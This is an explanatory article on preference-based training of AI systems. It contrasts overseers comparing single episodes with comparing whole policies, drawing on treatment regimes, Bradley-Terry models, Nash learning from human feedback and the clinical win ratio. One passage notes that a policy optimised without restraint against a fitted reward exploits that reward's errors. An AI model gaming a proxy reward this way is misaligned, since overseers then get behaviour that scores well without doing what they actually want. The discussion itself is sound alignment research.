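# Learning what overseers want by comparing whole policies instead of single episodes

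## Policies, episodes and two ways to ask for a preference

Preference-based training teaches an AI system what people want by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour, instead of writing the goal down as a formula. These people, called overseers, almost always compare single runs, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a robot moving. But they can also compare two whole ways of acting, such as a chatbot that asks a clarifying question before it gives medical advice and one that never does. The two kinds of comparison provide different information. Medical statisticians have long worked with the second kind, because a doctor who treats a chronic illness needs to know which plan is better for patients in general, and one patient doing better than another is only weak evidence of that.

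### A two-stage treatment

Suppose a doctor has two drugs, A and B. The doctor prescribes one for eight weeks, checks whether the patient has responded, and then prescribes again for another eight weeks. One complete plan, Switch, is to start with A, continue it if the patient responds, and change to B otherwise. Another plan, Stay, is to give A in both stages whatever happens.

Each plan is a policy, a decision rule that covers every situation that may arise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy can randomise. For Switch, the state is what the doctor knows when prescribing (the drug already tried and the response to it), and the action is the prescription. The medical term is "treatment regime", which Yu, Liu and Nemati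 (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe as a sequence of decisions about treatment type, dose or timing that depend on the patient's current health and treatment history. A treatment regime is a policy if the state includes that history.

An episode, or trajectory, is one run of a policy from start to finish. Here it is one patient's sixteen weeks: drug A, no response, drug B, recovery. The probability that a policy π produces a given episode τ is a product,

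P(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where ρ is the chance of the starting state, each π term is the chance that the policy picks that action, and each p term is the chance that the world (here, the patient's body) reacts in that way. Only the π terms belong to the policy. Everything else in the record is circumstance and luck.

A reward function assigns a number to each step. Let it be 1 for each stage that the patient ends in good health and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode, so 0, 1 or 2. The value of a policy is its expected return if the doctor followed it with every patient:

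J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With only two stages, it can be set to 1.

The figures in this example are invented. Half of all patients respond to A, and responders who continue it have an 80% chance of being well at the end. Non-responders have a 40% chance if they switch to B and a 20% chance if they stay on A.

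| | Switch | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Return of 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Return of 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Value | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Switch is the better policy, but a single pair of episodes is weak evidence about which policy to adopt. Both policies prescribe the same drugs to anyone who responds to A, so half of the records don't show which policy the doctor was following. If someone draws one patient at random from each policy, the Switch patient does better in 36% of draws, worse in 30%, and equally well in 34%.

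The same vocabulary fits a chatbot. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, one prompt and its completion make up a whole episode. The completion does not determine the next prompt, the reward covers the full response, and there is no discounting. Researchers can also model a longer conversation as an episode of many steps. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a distribution over responses to any prompt, so two responses to one prompt are a very small sample of the policy.

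### Learning from episode comparisons

The reward function above was easy to write because nothing depended on it. Reward functions for real problems are harder to write. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, describes a simulated cancer treatment whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60, and calls that figure "rather arbitrary". An overseer who cannot justify −60 may still be able to compare two courses of treatment and pick the one that went better.

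The usual method collects many such choices and works backwards to a reward function. It needs a model of how returns turn into choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(τ) is the return of an episode, the chance that the overseer prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

Equal returns give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%, so under this model an overseer comparing the record of a fully recovered patient with that of one who was never well would still choose the wrong record about one time in eight. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives the true reward of each option plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent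 and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly this formula. The formula depends only on differences between returns, so adding the same constant to every return changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point of the scale.

Fitting the reward function means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises the average of

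−log P(chosen episode preferred to rejected episode)

over all the pairs. A pair that the current reward function already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to the total, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 2.13, so the mistakes drive most of the adjustment.

The last step is to train a policy on the fitted reward. For a language model the objective is usually

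maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the model π_ref at which training began. The penalty is there because the fitted reward is only a proxy. A policy that pursues it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, first made this work at the scale of deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. While the policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it and the system refitted the reward function to all the answers so far. The fitting allowed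 for a 10% chance that a contractor had answered at random, since people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots learned a range of standard movements, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

Practice has changed since that experiment. In 2025 and 2026, language model developers treat preference training as one stage among several. After fine-tuning a model on example answers, they either fit a reward model and optimise against it or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the compared pairs. Other AI models supply many of the comparisons. Around that stage, as Lambert describes, developers use more and more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, take rewards from written rubrics, and distil several specialist models into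 one.

### Where policy comparison came from

The idea of ranking policies is older than the idea of comparing clips. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern field to two groups that worked independently in 2011. Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions available in a given state, in an early version of the framework by Fürnkranz and colleagues. The other group proposed ranking policies.

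*Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, addresses swarm robotics, the control of many small, unreliable robots that have to achieve something together. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and the results are inaccurate because no two manufactured robots are quite the same. An expert cannot easily write a reward function for one robot when the goal concerns the group, or show the robot what to do, but can watch and say which behaviour was better. In the paper's method, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the earlier ones, and a program fits a score to the rankings. The robot then searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown, and the process repeats.

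Akrour and colleagues scored each policy using the robot's log rather than its small neural network's 121 weights, because a slight change in those weights can send a robot left instead of right at a wall and alter everything after that. They grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the fraction of time the robot spent in each. The score was a weighted sum of these fractions, with the sum's weights fitted so that higher-ranked policies scored higher by a margin. In a maze, the method reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the rankings directly, without a fitted score. The "expert" in these tests was a software rule that favoured whichever robot got closer to the goal or arrived sooner.

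A year later came the successor, Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to ask the expert fewer questions, so they chose each demonstration for what the answer was likely to be worth. Many different weightings w are consistent with the rankings given so far. For a new demonstration u and the best earlier one u*, the ideal criterion is the average, over all those weightings, of the larger of the two scores:

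E[ max(w·u, w·u*) ]

A demonstration scores well on this measure if it has a real chance of beating the current favourite by a lot. The exact average is intractable, so APRIL approximates it. One of its two test problems, taken from the clinical trials literature, was to choose a monthly chemotherapy dose based on the patient's tumour size and toxicity level. A policy for this problem is a treatment regime in the medical sense. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL matched a rival method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

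Both papers describe the expert as ranking policies, but the expert saw only one run of each. The 2012 paper explicitly uses "demonstration" and "trajectory" interchangeably. This does little harm when the controller is deterministic, the starting point is fixed and there is no noise, because every run of a policy is then the same. The experiments did not always meet those conditions. A test with two robots used random starting positions, and the chemotherapy simulation included random variation and a random risk of death. In that simulation, the software averaged over 11 simulated courses of treatment to decide which policy to demonstrate, but the expert judged each policy on a single course. The mathematics distinguished policies from trajectories (APRIL defines a policy's score as the average score of its trajectories), but the question put to the expert did not.

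Fürnkranz and colleagues, who clearly distinguished preferences over trajectories from preferences over policies, described the 2011 method as working with the latter. They added in a footnote that they assumed the expert saw "representative" trajectories, but that the 2011 paper left this unclear. How representative the runs are matters a good deal, because someone who picks a typical Switch patient and a typical Stay patient has already largely compared the policies, whereas someone who draws one of each at random has the 36-to-30 odds computed above.

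Later work moved towards smaller units. Akrour and colleagues had suspected that an expert might like or dislike a fragment of a run more than the whole. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach, but they replaced whole trajectories with clips and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues listed ten examples of feedback, from rankings of trajectories to corrections and natural language, but none was a comparison of policies. The field mostly never asked for preferences between policies as distinct from preferences between episodes, so it has not properly tested policy comparison and rejected it.

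### Four questions about any comparison

An overseer may judge Switch from a written description, a batch of fifty patient records, or a single record. Only the first two come close to a judgement of the policy. Even an overseer who knew every probability in the table would have to decide what "better" means, because a higher average and a better chance of winning a random pairing are different standards.

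Another consideration is what the answers can identify, meaning what an unlimited number of them from the overseer would determine. No number of records of patients who responded to A can distinguish Switch from Stay.

Noise and confounding have to be handled separately. The worse policy won 30% of the random pairings by luck, and a larger sample averages luck out. A confounder is something that affects both the choice of action or policy and how well the episode goes. If doctors change the drug only for their sickest patients, switching will look harmful in the records, and collecting more of the same records will make the wrong answer look more certain. Trials randomly assign regimes to patients largely to break this link between how sick patients are and which treatment they get.

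Finally, comparing policies takes more episodes and more human judgement than comparing clips. The 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair of clips. Nobody can read fifty patient records in that time, so a policy comparison is only worth requesting if it gives the overseer much more information than a clip does.

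## Three meanings of preferring one policy to another

Switch is better than Stay both in value and in random pairings of patients. But these two standards do not always agree, and an overseer who judges a whole policy may use neither. If a training method collects answers about one standard but optimises another, it can learn the wrong policy even if every answer is accurate.

### Value, win probability and direct judgement

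Judged by value, π is better than π′ if J(π) > J(π′). Only the average return counts, so one very good episode can make up for many slightly bad ones. Because J gives each policy a single number, the ranking cannot contain cycles.

The win probability ignores how much better one episode is than another. Draw one episode, τ, from π and another, τ′, from π′, and ask the overseer which is better:

W(π, π′) = P(overseer prefers τ) + ½ × P(overseer has no preference)

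A policy π beats π′ if W(π, π′) is above one half. Switch beats Stay because W(Switch, Stay) is 36% plus half of 34%, or 53%.

A direct judgement is the overseer's choice between two policies considered as wholes. The overseer may work out the averages or consider which policy would usually do better, but doesn't have to do either. Suppose two chatbots give wrong answers equally often, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes all of them with people who write in Welsh. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the two have the same value and neither beats the other, yet many overseers would reject the chatbot that fails Welsh speakers.

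Value and win probability rank policies the same way in some common cases, including when returns are normally distributed and when every episode simply succeeds or fails (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014, *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm*). In the success-or-failure case, a policy with success rate p has a win probability of ½ + (p − p′)/2 against a policy with success rate p′. But a small change in reward can make the two rankings disagree. If a success is worth 1, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time has a 30% win probability against one that succeeds 50% of the time. If the weaker policy also earns a bonus of 0.1 in every episode, say for politeness, its value is 0.2 against 0.5, but it wins every pairing that used to be a tie, and its win probability rises to 55%.

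### A gamble that loses nine times in ten

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe a simple choice in which the two standards give opposite answers. One action pays 1 for certain. The other is a gamble that pays D with probability 1/D and 1 − ε otherwise. With D = 10 and ε = 0.5, the gamble's value is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45

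So the gamble is worth 45% more than the sure payment. But an overseer who compares one episode of each will prefer the gamble only when it pays 10, which happens 10% of the time. The overseer makes no mistakes, and more comparisons of this kind would only confirm the 10% figure.

Larger batches help. Suppose the overseer sees n episodes of each action and picks the batch with the higher average. If the gamble pays 10 in k of its n episodes, its total is

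10k + 0.5(n − k) = 0.5n + 9.5k

and the sure payment's total is n. The gamble's batch therefore wins if k is greater than n/19. In any batch of up to 18 episodes a single payout of 10 is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 1 − 0.656 = 34% for four episodes and 1 − 0.478 = 52% for seven.

| Episodes in each batch | Payouts of 10 needed | Gamble's batch wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
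| 4 | 1 | 34% |
| 7 | 1 | 52% |
| 18 | 1 | 85% |
| 19 | 2 | 58% |
| 37 | 2 | 90% |
| 38 | 3 | 75% |

The win rate sometimes falls as the number of episodes grows. With 19 episodes, one payout of 10 and eighteen of 0.5 add up to exactly 19, which is a tie. The chance of no large payout is 0.9¹⁹ = 13.5% and the chance of exactly one is 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ = 28.5%, which leaves a 58% chance of two or more and therefore a win. Counting each tie as half a win would give 72%, still well below the 85% for 18 episodes. A smaller drop occurs at 38 episodes. An experimenter who tried batches of 18 and then 19 might conclude that more evidence had made the overseer worse at the task.

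Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on a version of this problem with D = 10. Their learning algorithm settled on the worse policy with batches of two or four episodes and found the better one with large batches. They also prove that the best action always wins most of its comparisons if the batches are large enough, and that the size needed depends on the spread of returns and the gap between the actions. Their simulated overseer calculates each batch's average perfectly, but someone who skims seven records and judges by the typical one would still choose the sure payment.

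That person might not be wrong. The gamble is plainly better if the payments are money and one organisation collects them all. But if each episode is a different patient, the gamble leaves nine patients in ten worse off, and an overseer who knows every number above could still reject it.

### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Win probability has a second problem when there are three or more policies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example similar to a set of trick dice, in which each policy produces one of three scores with equal probability and the higher score wins.

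| Policy | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Green |
| Green | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Blue |
| Blue | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Red |

Red beats Green in five of the nine possible pairings, because its 9 beats all of Green's numbers and its 2 and 4 both beat the 1. Green beats Blue, and Blue beats Red, also in five of nine pairings each. So whichever policy an overseer adopts, another one beats it. Comparing the policies' values doesn't settle the choice either, because all three are equal. If Red's 9 were a 900, the cycle would stay the same, but Red would have the highest value, 302.

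A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues treat the same numbers as scores that three people give to three responses. Each person ranks the responses in a clear order, but two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. This matters for AI training because developers usually pool the answers of many people.

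Busa-Fekete and colleagues wanted to search for good policies using only comparisons between episodes, so they needed a definition of "best" that still works when preferences form cycles. They borrowed several such definitions from voting theory.

A Condorcet winner is a policy that no other policy beats, though some authors require it to beat all the others outright. Between the gamble and the sure payment, the Condorcet winner is the sure payment if the overseer compares single episodes and the gamble if the overseer compares batches of seven. There is no Condorcet winner among Red, Green and Blue.

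The Smith set, which always exists, is the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside the group. If there is an outright winner, the set contains only that policy. For the three dice, it contains all three. A fourth policy that always scored 2.5 would be outside the set, because each die beats 2.5 at least two-thirds of the time. The Smith set rules out clearly inferior policies but does not choose among the rest.

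Copeland's method ranks policies by how many other policies each one beats. Every member of the Smith set ranks above every non-member, because members beat all non-members and non-members can beat only each other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues built their algorithm on this ranking, and it runs episodes of the competing policies until it can identify the top-ranked ones with confidence.

The weakness of Copeland's method is that the ranking depends on which other policies are being compared. Red, Green and Blue each beat one rival, so they tie. If we add Grey, which always scores 5.5, it beats Red and Blue but loses to Green, whose 6 and 8 are both higher. Green has now beaten two rivals and Red only one, so Green ranks above Red, although neither policy has changed and Red still beats Green head to head.

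The last repair is to pick Red, Green or Blue at random before each episode, with equal probability, and follow that policy to the end. Against Red, this mixture wins half the time when it picks Red, 4/9 of the time when it picks Green and 5/9 when it picks Blue, which averages to one half. The same is true against Green and Blue, so none of the three policies beats the mixture. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists more generally by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and the one whose episode the overseer prefers wins. The game is symmetric, so a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. An equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many policies, and for continuous families the proof requires some continuity conditions.

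"Winner" is too strong a word for a mixture that only draws with all three of its rivals. Its value is the average of theirs, so if Red's 9 were a 900, randomising would lose most of the benefit of always choosing Red.

### Training for a policy that nothing beats

Training on a fitted reward function pursues value. Munos and colleagues proposed pursuing win probability instead. They train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. No response has a score of its own, so the model can represent a cycle. Then they look for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

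π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of W(π, π′)

Here W compares two responses to the same prompt and averages over prompts. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which gives Nash learning from human feedback its name. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this solution is also known as a von Neumann winner. The idea is the same as the dice mixture, except that a language model already randomises over responses, so it can be the mixture itself.

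At each training step, the model writes one response to a prompt, and a blend of the current model and the initial model writes a second. The reward is the preference model's estimate for that pair, with the usual KL penalty.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices perfectly, the policy that wins more comparisons can differ from the one with the higher average reward. Munos and colleagues give three responses scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and suppose that the policy must use the first response twice as often as the second. A mixture of the first two in that proportion has an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third response beats that mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. Without the restriction, always giving the second response would be best by both measures. A KL penalty acts as a softer restriction, so the same conflict can arise in ordinary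 training.

The case for Nash learning is strongest when people disagree. In another example, three groups of nearly equal size each prefer a different response. Reward training picks a single response, and a tiny change in the size of the groups makes it switch to another. The Nash solution gives each response about a third of the time, and the same change shifts these proportions only slightly.

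As in APRIL, though, the objective concerns whole policies while the data are comparisons of single episodes. If overseers compared one outcome of the gamble with one sure payment at a time, Nash learning would settle on the sure payment.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this can lose in the worst case. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, where a larger parameter β makes people choose the response with higher utility more reliably. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is highest. Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person answers only one question. Reward training has a distortion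 of at least about β, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially in β or without bound.

The gamble fits this framework if we replace chance with disagreement. Suppose one person in ten gets 10 from response A, the other nine get 0.5, and everyone gets 1 from response B. Dividing these numbers by 10 puts them on the required scale, with β = 10. People choose A over B 44% of the time, so Nash learning picks B, even though A's average is 1.45 times as high. The theoretical limit on this factor for β = 10 is about 5. Nash learning has the best guarantee available, but it is weak because people who only say which response they prefer do not reveal how much they care.

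Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use voting theory in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* to explain what Nash learning chooses. If no pair of responses is exactly tied, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise mixes responses from the Smith set. To find the Condorcet winner, the preference model only has to get the direction of each majority right, not its size. However, no smooth payoff rule can guarantee that the equilibrium reproduces a chosen distribution of responses, such as one that exactly reflects the spread of opinion.

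Close majorities are therefore the weak point. For example, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another language model judge them in pairs. The reward-trained model won 51.1% of comparisons against a self-play version of Nash learning, the self-play version won 50.1% against one of the blended versions, and that blended version won 50.1% against the reward-trained model. These results form a cycle, but it is probably noise because two of the three margins are so thin.

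Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. In their method, the opponent chooses a rival policy and can also alter the table of preference probabilities, within a fixed distance of the estimated table. This makes a response that depends on a 50.1% majority much less attractive. On small artificial problems, the method improved the worst-case result over standard Nash learning every time, and outside AI judges preferred its summaries in five of six configurations.

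Other recent work has mostly improved the optimisation. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple update rule converges quickly to the exact equilibrium without a KL penalty, if there is an equilibrium that uses every response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard iterative method can explore too little, so that its losses during learning grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, and proposes a version that avoids this. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which many image generators use. All three papers still compare policies by win probability.

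### The win ratio in clinical trials

Medical statisticians arrived at win probability because a heart trial may record deaths, strokes and hospital stays, and nobody wants to say how many hospital stays equal one death. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, describe the usual solution, which is to compare every treated patient with every control patient over the period when both were under observation. If one patient in a pair died first, the other wins. If neither died, the patient who had a stroke later, or not at all, wins. If neither had a stroke, the one with fewer hospital stays for heart failure wins, and if they had the same number, the pair is a tie.

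This is generalised pairwise comparison. Its best-known summary measure is the win ratio, which dates from 2012. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) recommends the win odds instead, which split ties equally between the two sides.

| Measure | Formula | Switch against Stay | Gamble against sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | wins ÷ losses | 1.20 | 0.11 |
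| Win odds | (wins + half of ties) ÷ (losses + half of ties) | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| Net benefit | (wins − losses) ÷ all pairs | +6% | −80% |

Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) object in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* that the win ratio ignores ties and weights every level of the hierarchy equally. Both complaints are fair. If a treatment wins 1% of pairs, loses 0.5% and ties the rest, its win ratio is 2, but its win odds are only 1.01. If another treatment wins 4% of pairs on deaths and loses 6%, but wins 30% on hospital stays and loses 20%, equal weighting gives it a win ratio of 34/26, or 1.31, even though more of the treated patients died early.

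Defenders of the win ratio can reply that the conventional analysis is worse. That analysis usually measures the time to the first event of any kind, as *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* explains, so a hospital stay in March counts for more than a death in April. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends choosing the hierarchy carefully, reporting other measures such as the difference between wins and losses, and using margins so that trivial differences in a numerical outcome do not count as wins. These precautions are sensible, and the first table of any such trial should show wins and losses separately for each level, but even with them a win ratio does not measure average benefit.

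Even and Josse raise a deeper objection about which patients to compare. Suppose, using the numbers on the dice, that three equally common types of patient score 9, 2 and 4 with a treatment and 1, 6 and 8 without it. If the trial compares every treated patient with every untreated one, the treatment wins 5/9 of the pairs. If it compares only patients of the same type, the treatment wins for the first type and loses for the other two. The average score is 5 with or without the treatment. So on the same data, the treatment looks better, worse or no different, depending on the standard.

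A doctor would most like to know the chance that a given patient does better with the treatment than without it. No trial can measure this directly, since each patient receives only one of the two. Even and Josse propose comparing patients who match on recorded characteristics, which comes closer but cannot account for unrecorded differences. In CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid for brain injury with more than 12,000 patients, their method gave a statistically significant result where the traditional pairwise methods did not. Preference training for chatbots already matches on one characteristic, because the two responses being compared answer the same prompt.

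Matching also suggests a way to learn a treatment rule, which is to treat only the kinds of patient for whom the net benefit is positive. *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (2025) uses data from randomised trials to extend this from a few fixed groups to any set of patient characteristics, including continuous ones such as age. *Win-Ratio Regression for Prioritized Composite Outcomes in Observational Studies* (2026) estimates win ratios from ordinary health records, in which the treatment groups may have differed from the start, and applies the method to chemotherapy for breast cancer.

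Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, extend the win ratio to treatment regimes that unfold over several stages. They don't use it to define the best regime, because regimes can again beat each other in a circle. Instead, they use the average of each outcome. For a patient with a given history, they keep the regimes whose average on the most important outcome is within a clinically negligible margin of the best possible. From those, they keep the ones that are also near the best possible on the second outcome, and so on down the list. If no remaining regime is near the best possible on the next outcome, they choose the one that does best on it. Any regime that is clearly better than the chosen one on some outcome must then be clearly worse on a more important one.

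Duke and colleagues tried this on a trial of online HIV prevention programmes for young men. The outcomes, in order of priority, were risky sex, HIV testing and confidence in using condoms. The rule compares whole regimes rather than pairs of patients. It doesn't add the outcomes into a single return, so the experts had to supply an order of priorities and a margin for each outcome, but not how much of one outcome was worth how much of another.

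## What each kind of feedback can identify about the overseer's goals

The experts in the HIV trial did not have to supply exchange rates between outcomes. A reward function contains these rates, so a program that fits one must either get them from the overseer's answers or make them up. Some goals fit no reward function, which is a separate difficulty. But even if the overseer has a reward function and will answer any number of questions, parts of it cannot be identified, and which parts depends on whether the overseer compares episodes or policies.

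### Reward functions that produce the same answers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f. It takes a reward function and returns all the answers that an overseer with that reward function would give. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ fall into the same group if

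f(r₁) = f(r₂)

Even unlimited feedback reveals only which group the overseer's reward function belongs to. That is enough to compute some g(r), such as the best policy, as long as f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

The groups are easiest to describe by the changes that turn one member into another. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so r₂ = c × r₁. This keeps returns in the same order. If c = 100, for example, returns of 1 and 2 become 100 and 200.

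Potential shaping moves reward between steps. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, add it when an episode enters the state, and subtract it when the episode leaves:

r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. In the two-drug example, let Φ be 3 for patients who have just responded to drug A and 0 for everyone else. For a responder, the reward rises by 3 in the first stage and falls by 3 in the second, so the return doesn't change. In general, the return of a complete episode falls by Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state.

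Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the different results of an action but keeps their average:

E[ r₂(s, a, s′) ] = E[ r₁(s, a, s′) ]

where s′ varies with the probabilities p(s′ | s, a).

With these definitions, Skalse and colleagues' results on comparisons fit in a table. "Noisy" means the overseer follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in returns multiplied by a known β. "Error-free" means the overseer prefers τ₁ exactly when R(τ₁) > R(τ₂). A lottery D is a probability distribution over episodes, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. The overseer prefers the lottery with the higher expected return.

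| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward function that alter no answer |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of complete episodes | The same shaping, positive scaling and possibly others |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete episodes | The same shaping and positive scaling, and no others |

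In every row, the rewards for steps that can never occur also remain unknown.

Clips reveal more than complete episodes because a clip can stop halfway. A clip that ended just after a patient responded to drug A would include the extra 3 but not the later deduction. The result also requires the overseer to compare a single step with a clip that has no steps, which fixes the zero point of the scale. The contractors who watched Atari clips in 2017 could not make that comparison.

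Chatbot data have a different gap, because the two responses in a pair nearly always answer the same prompt. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that they are comparable only among items connected by a chain of comparisons. If no comparison links responses to different prompts, each prompt can have its own zero point. This does not affect the choice of policy, because the chatbot does not choose its prompts.

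Surprisingly, the table shows that an overseer who makes mistakes reveals more about their goals than one who makes none.

### When a chatbot should decline to answer

Suppose each episode is one question. A wrong answer is worth 0, a right answer is worth 1, and "I don't know" is worth u, which is between 0 and 1. A chatbot with a 60% chance of being right should answer if u is 0.3 and decline if u is 0.9.

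An error-free overseer prefers a right answer to "I don't know" and prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer. These preferences are the same for every u between 0 and 1, so after those two comparisons, further comparisons of single answers add no information about u.

Now let the overseer compare two policies. One always declines, so its value is u. The other always answers and is right with probability p, so its value is p. The overseer prefers the first policy exactly when u is greater than p, and the questioner can choose p. If u is really 0.7, the questions might go like this:

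| p | Preferred policy | What is now known about u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always decline | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Always answer | Between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Always decline | Between 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | Always decline | Between 0.6875 and 0.75 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten error-free answers locate u within 1/1024.

The method works only if the overseer judges policies by value. The answering policy's win probability is p regardless of u, so an overseer who judged by win probability would switch answers at p = 0.5 for every u, and we could learn nothing about u from the answers.

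Long episodes can also reveal u, because an episode with several questions works like a small batch. Suppose an episode consists of ten questions and the return is the plain sum. Declining all of them gives 10u, while k right answers and 10 − k wrong ones give k, so an error-free comparison of these two episodes reveals whether u is greater than k/10. What error-free comparisons can identify therefore depends on the environment. For clips, Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons never reveal the scale of the rewards. At best, they reveal everything except the scale. At worst, they reveal only the order of the rewards for single steps and which of those rewards are zero. Each extreme occurs in some environments.

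### An operation with two outcomes

Policy comparisons can also miss differences between reward functions. Suppose that after an operation, half of all patients can walk unaided and the other half can walk with a stick, and the surgeon cannot predict which result a patient will get. One reward function gives 10 for walking unaided and 0 for walking with a stick, while another gives 5 for each, so the operation's expected reward is 5 under both.

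Under both reward functions, an operation is worth 5 on average. A policy that operates on a fraction m of patients therefore has the same value under both, 5m plus the value from the other patients. Every policy comparison comes out the same, so no number of them can distinguish rewards of 10 and 0 from rewards of 5 and 5. A single comparison between two episodes can, because an overseer with the first reward function prefers the episode where the patient walks unaided, while an overseer with the second has no preference.

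So each source can give information that the other doesn't. Policy comparisons can reveal u when error-free rankings of single episodes cannot, and episode comparisons can distinguish the outcomes of the operation. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone, though some may remain. For example, suppose the alternative to the operation is physiotherapy, which is always worth 6. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the operation's outcomes then give the same rankings of outcomes and policies as rewards of 9 and 1.

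### What mistakes reveal about strength of preference

Noisy episode comparisons seem to escape the problem with u. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of a choice is proportional to the difference in return:

log( P(τ₁ preferred) / P(τ₂ preferred) ) = β × (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))

Suppose the overseer picks "I don't know" over a wrong answer 80% of the time, and a right answer over "I don't know" 60% of the time. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the step from wrong to "I don't know" is 77% of the distance from wrong to right. On a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1, the value of "I don't know", u, is therefore 0.77. This estimate uses only comparisons of single episodes, not policies, and treats the overseer's error rate as a measure of how close two episodes are in value.

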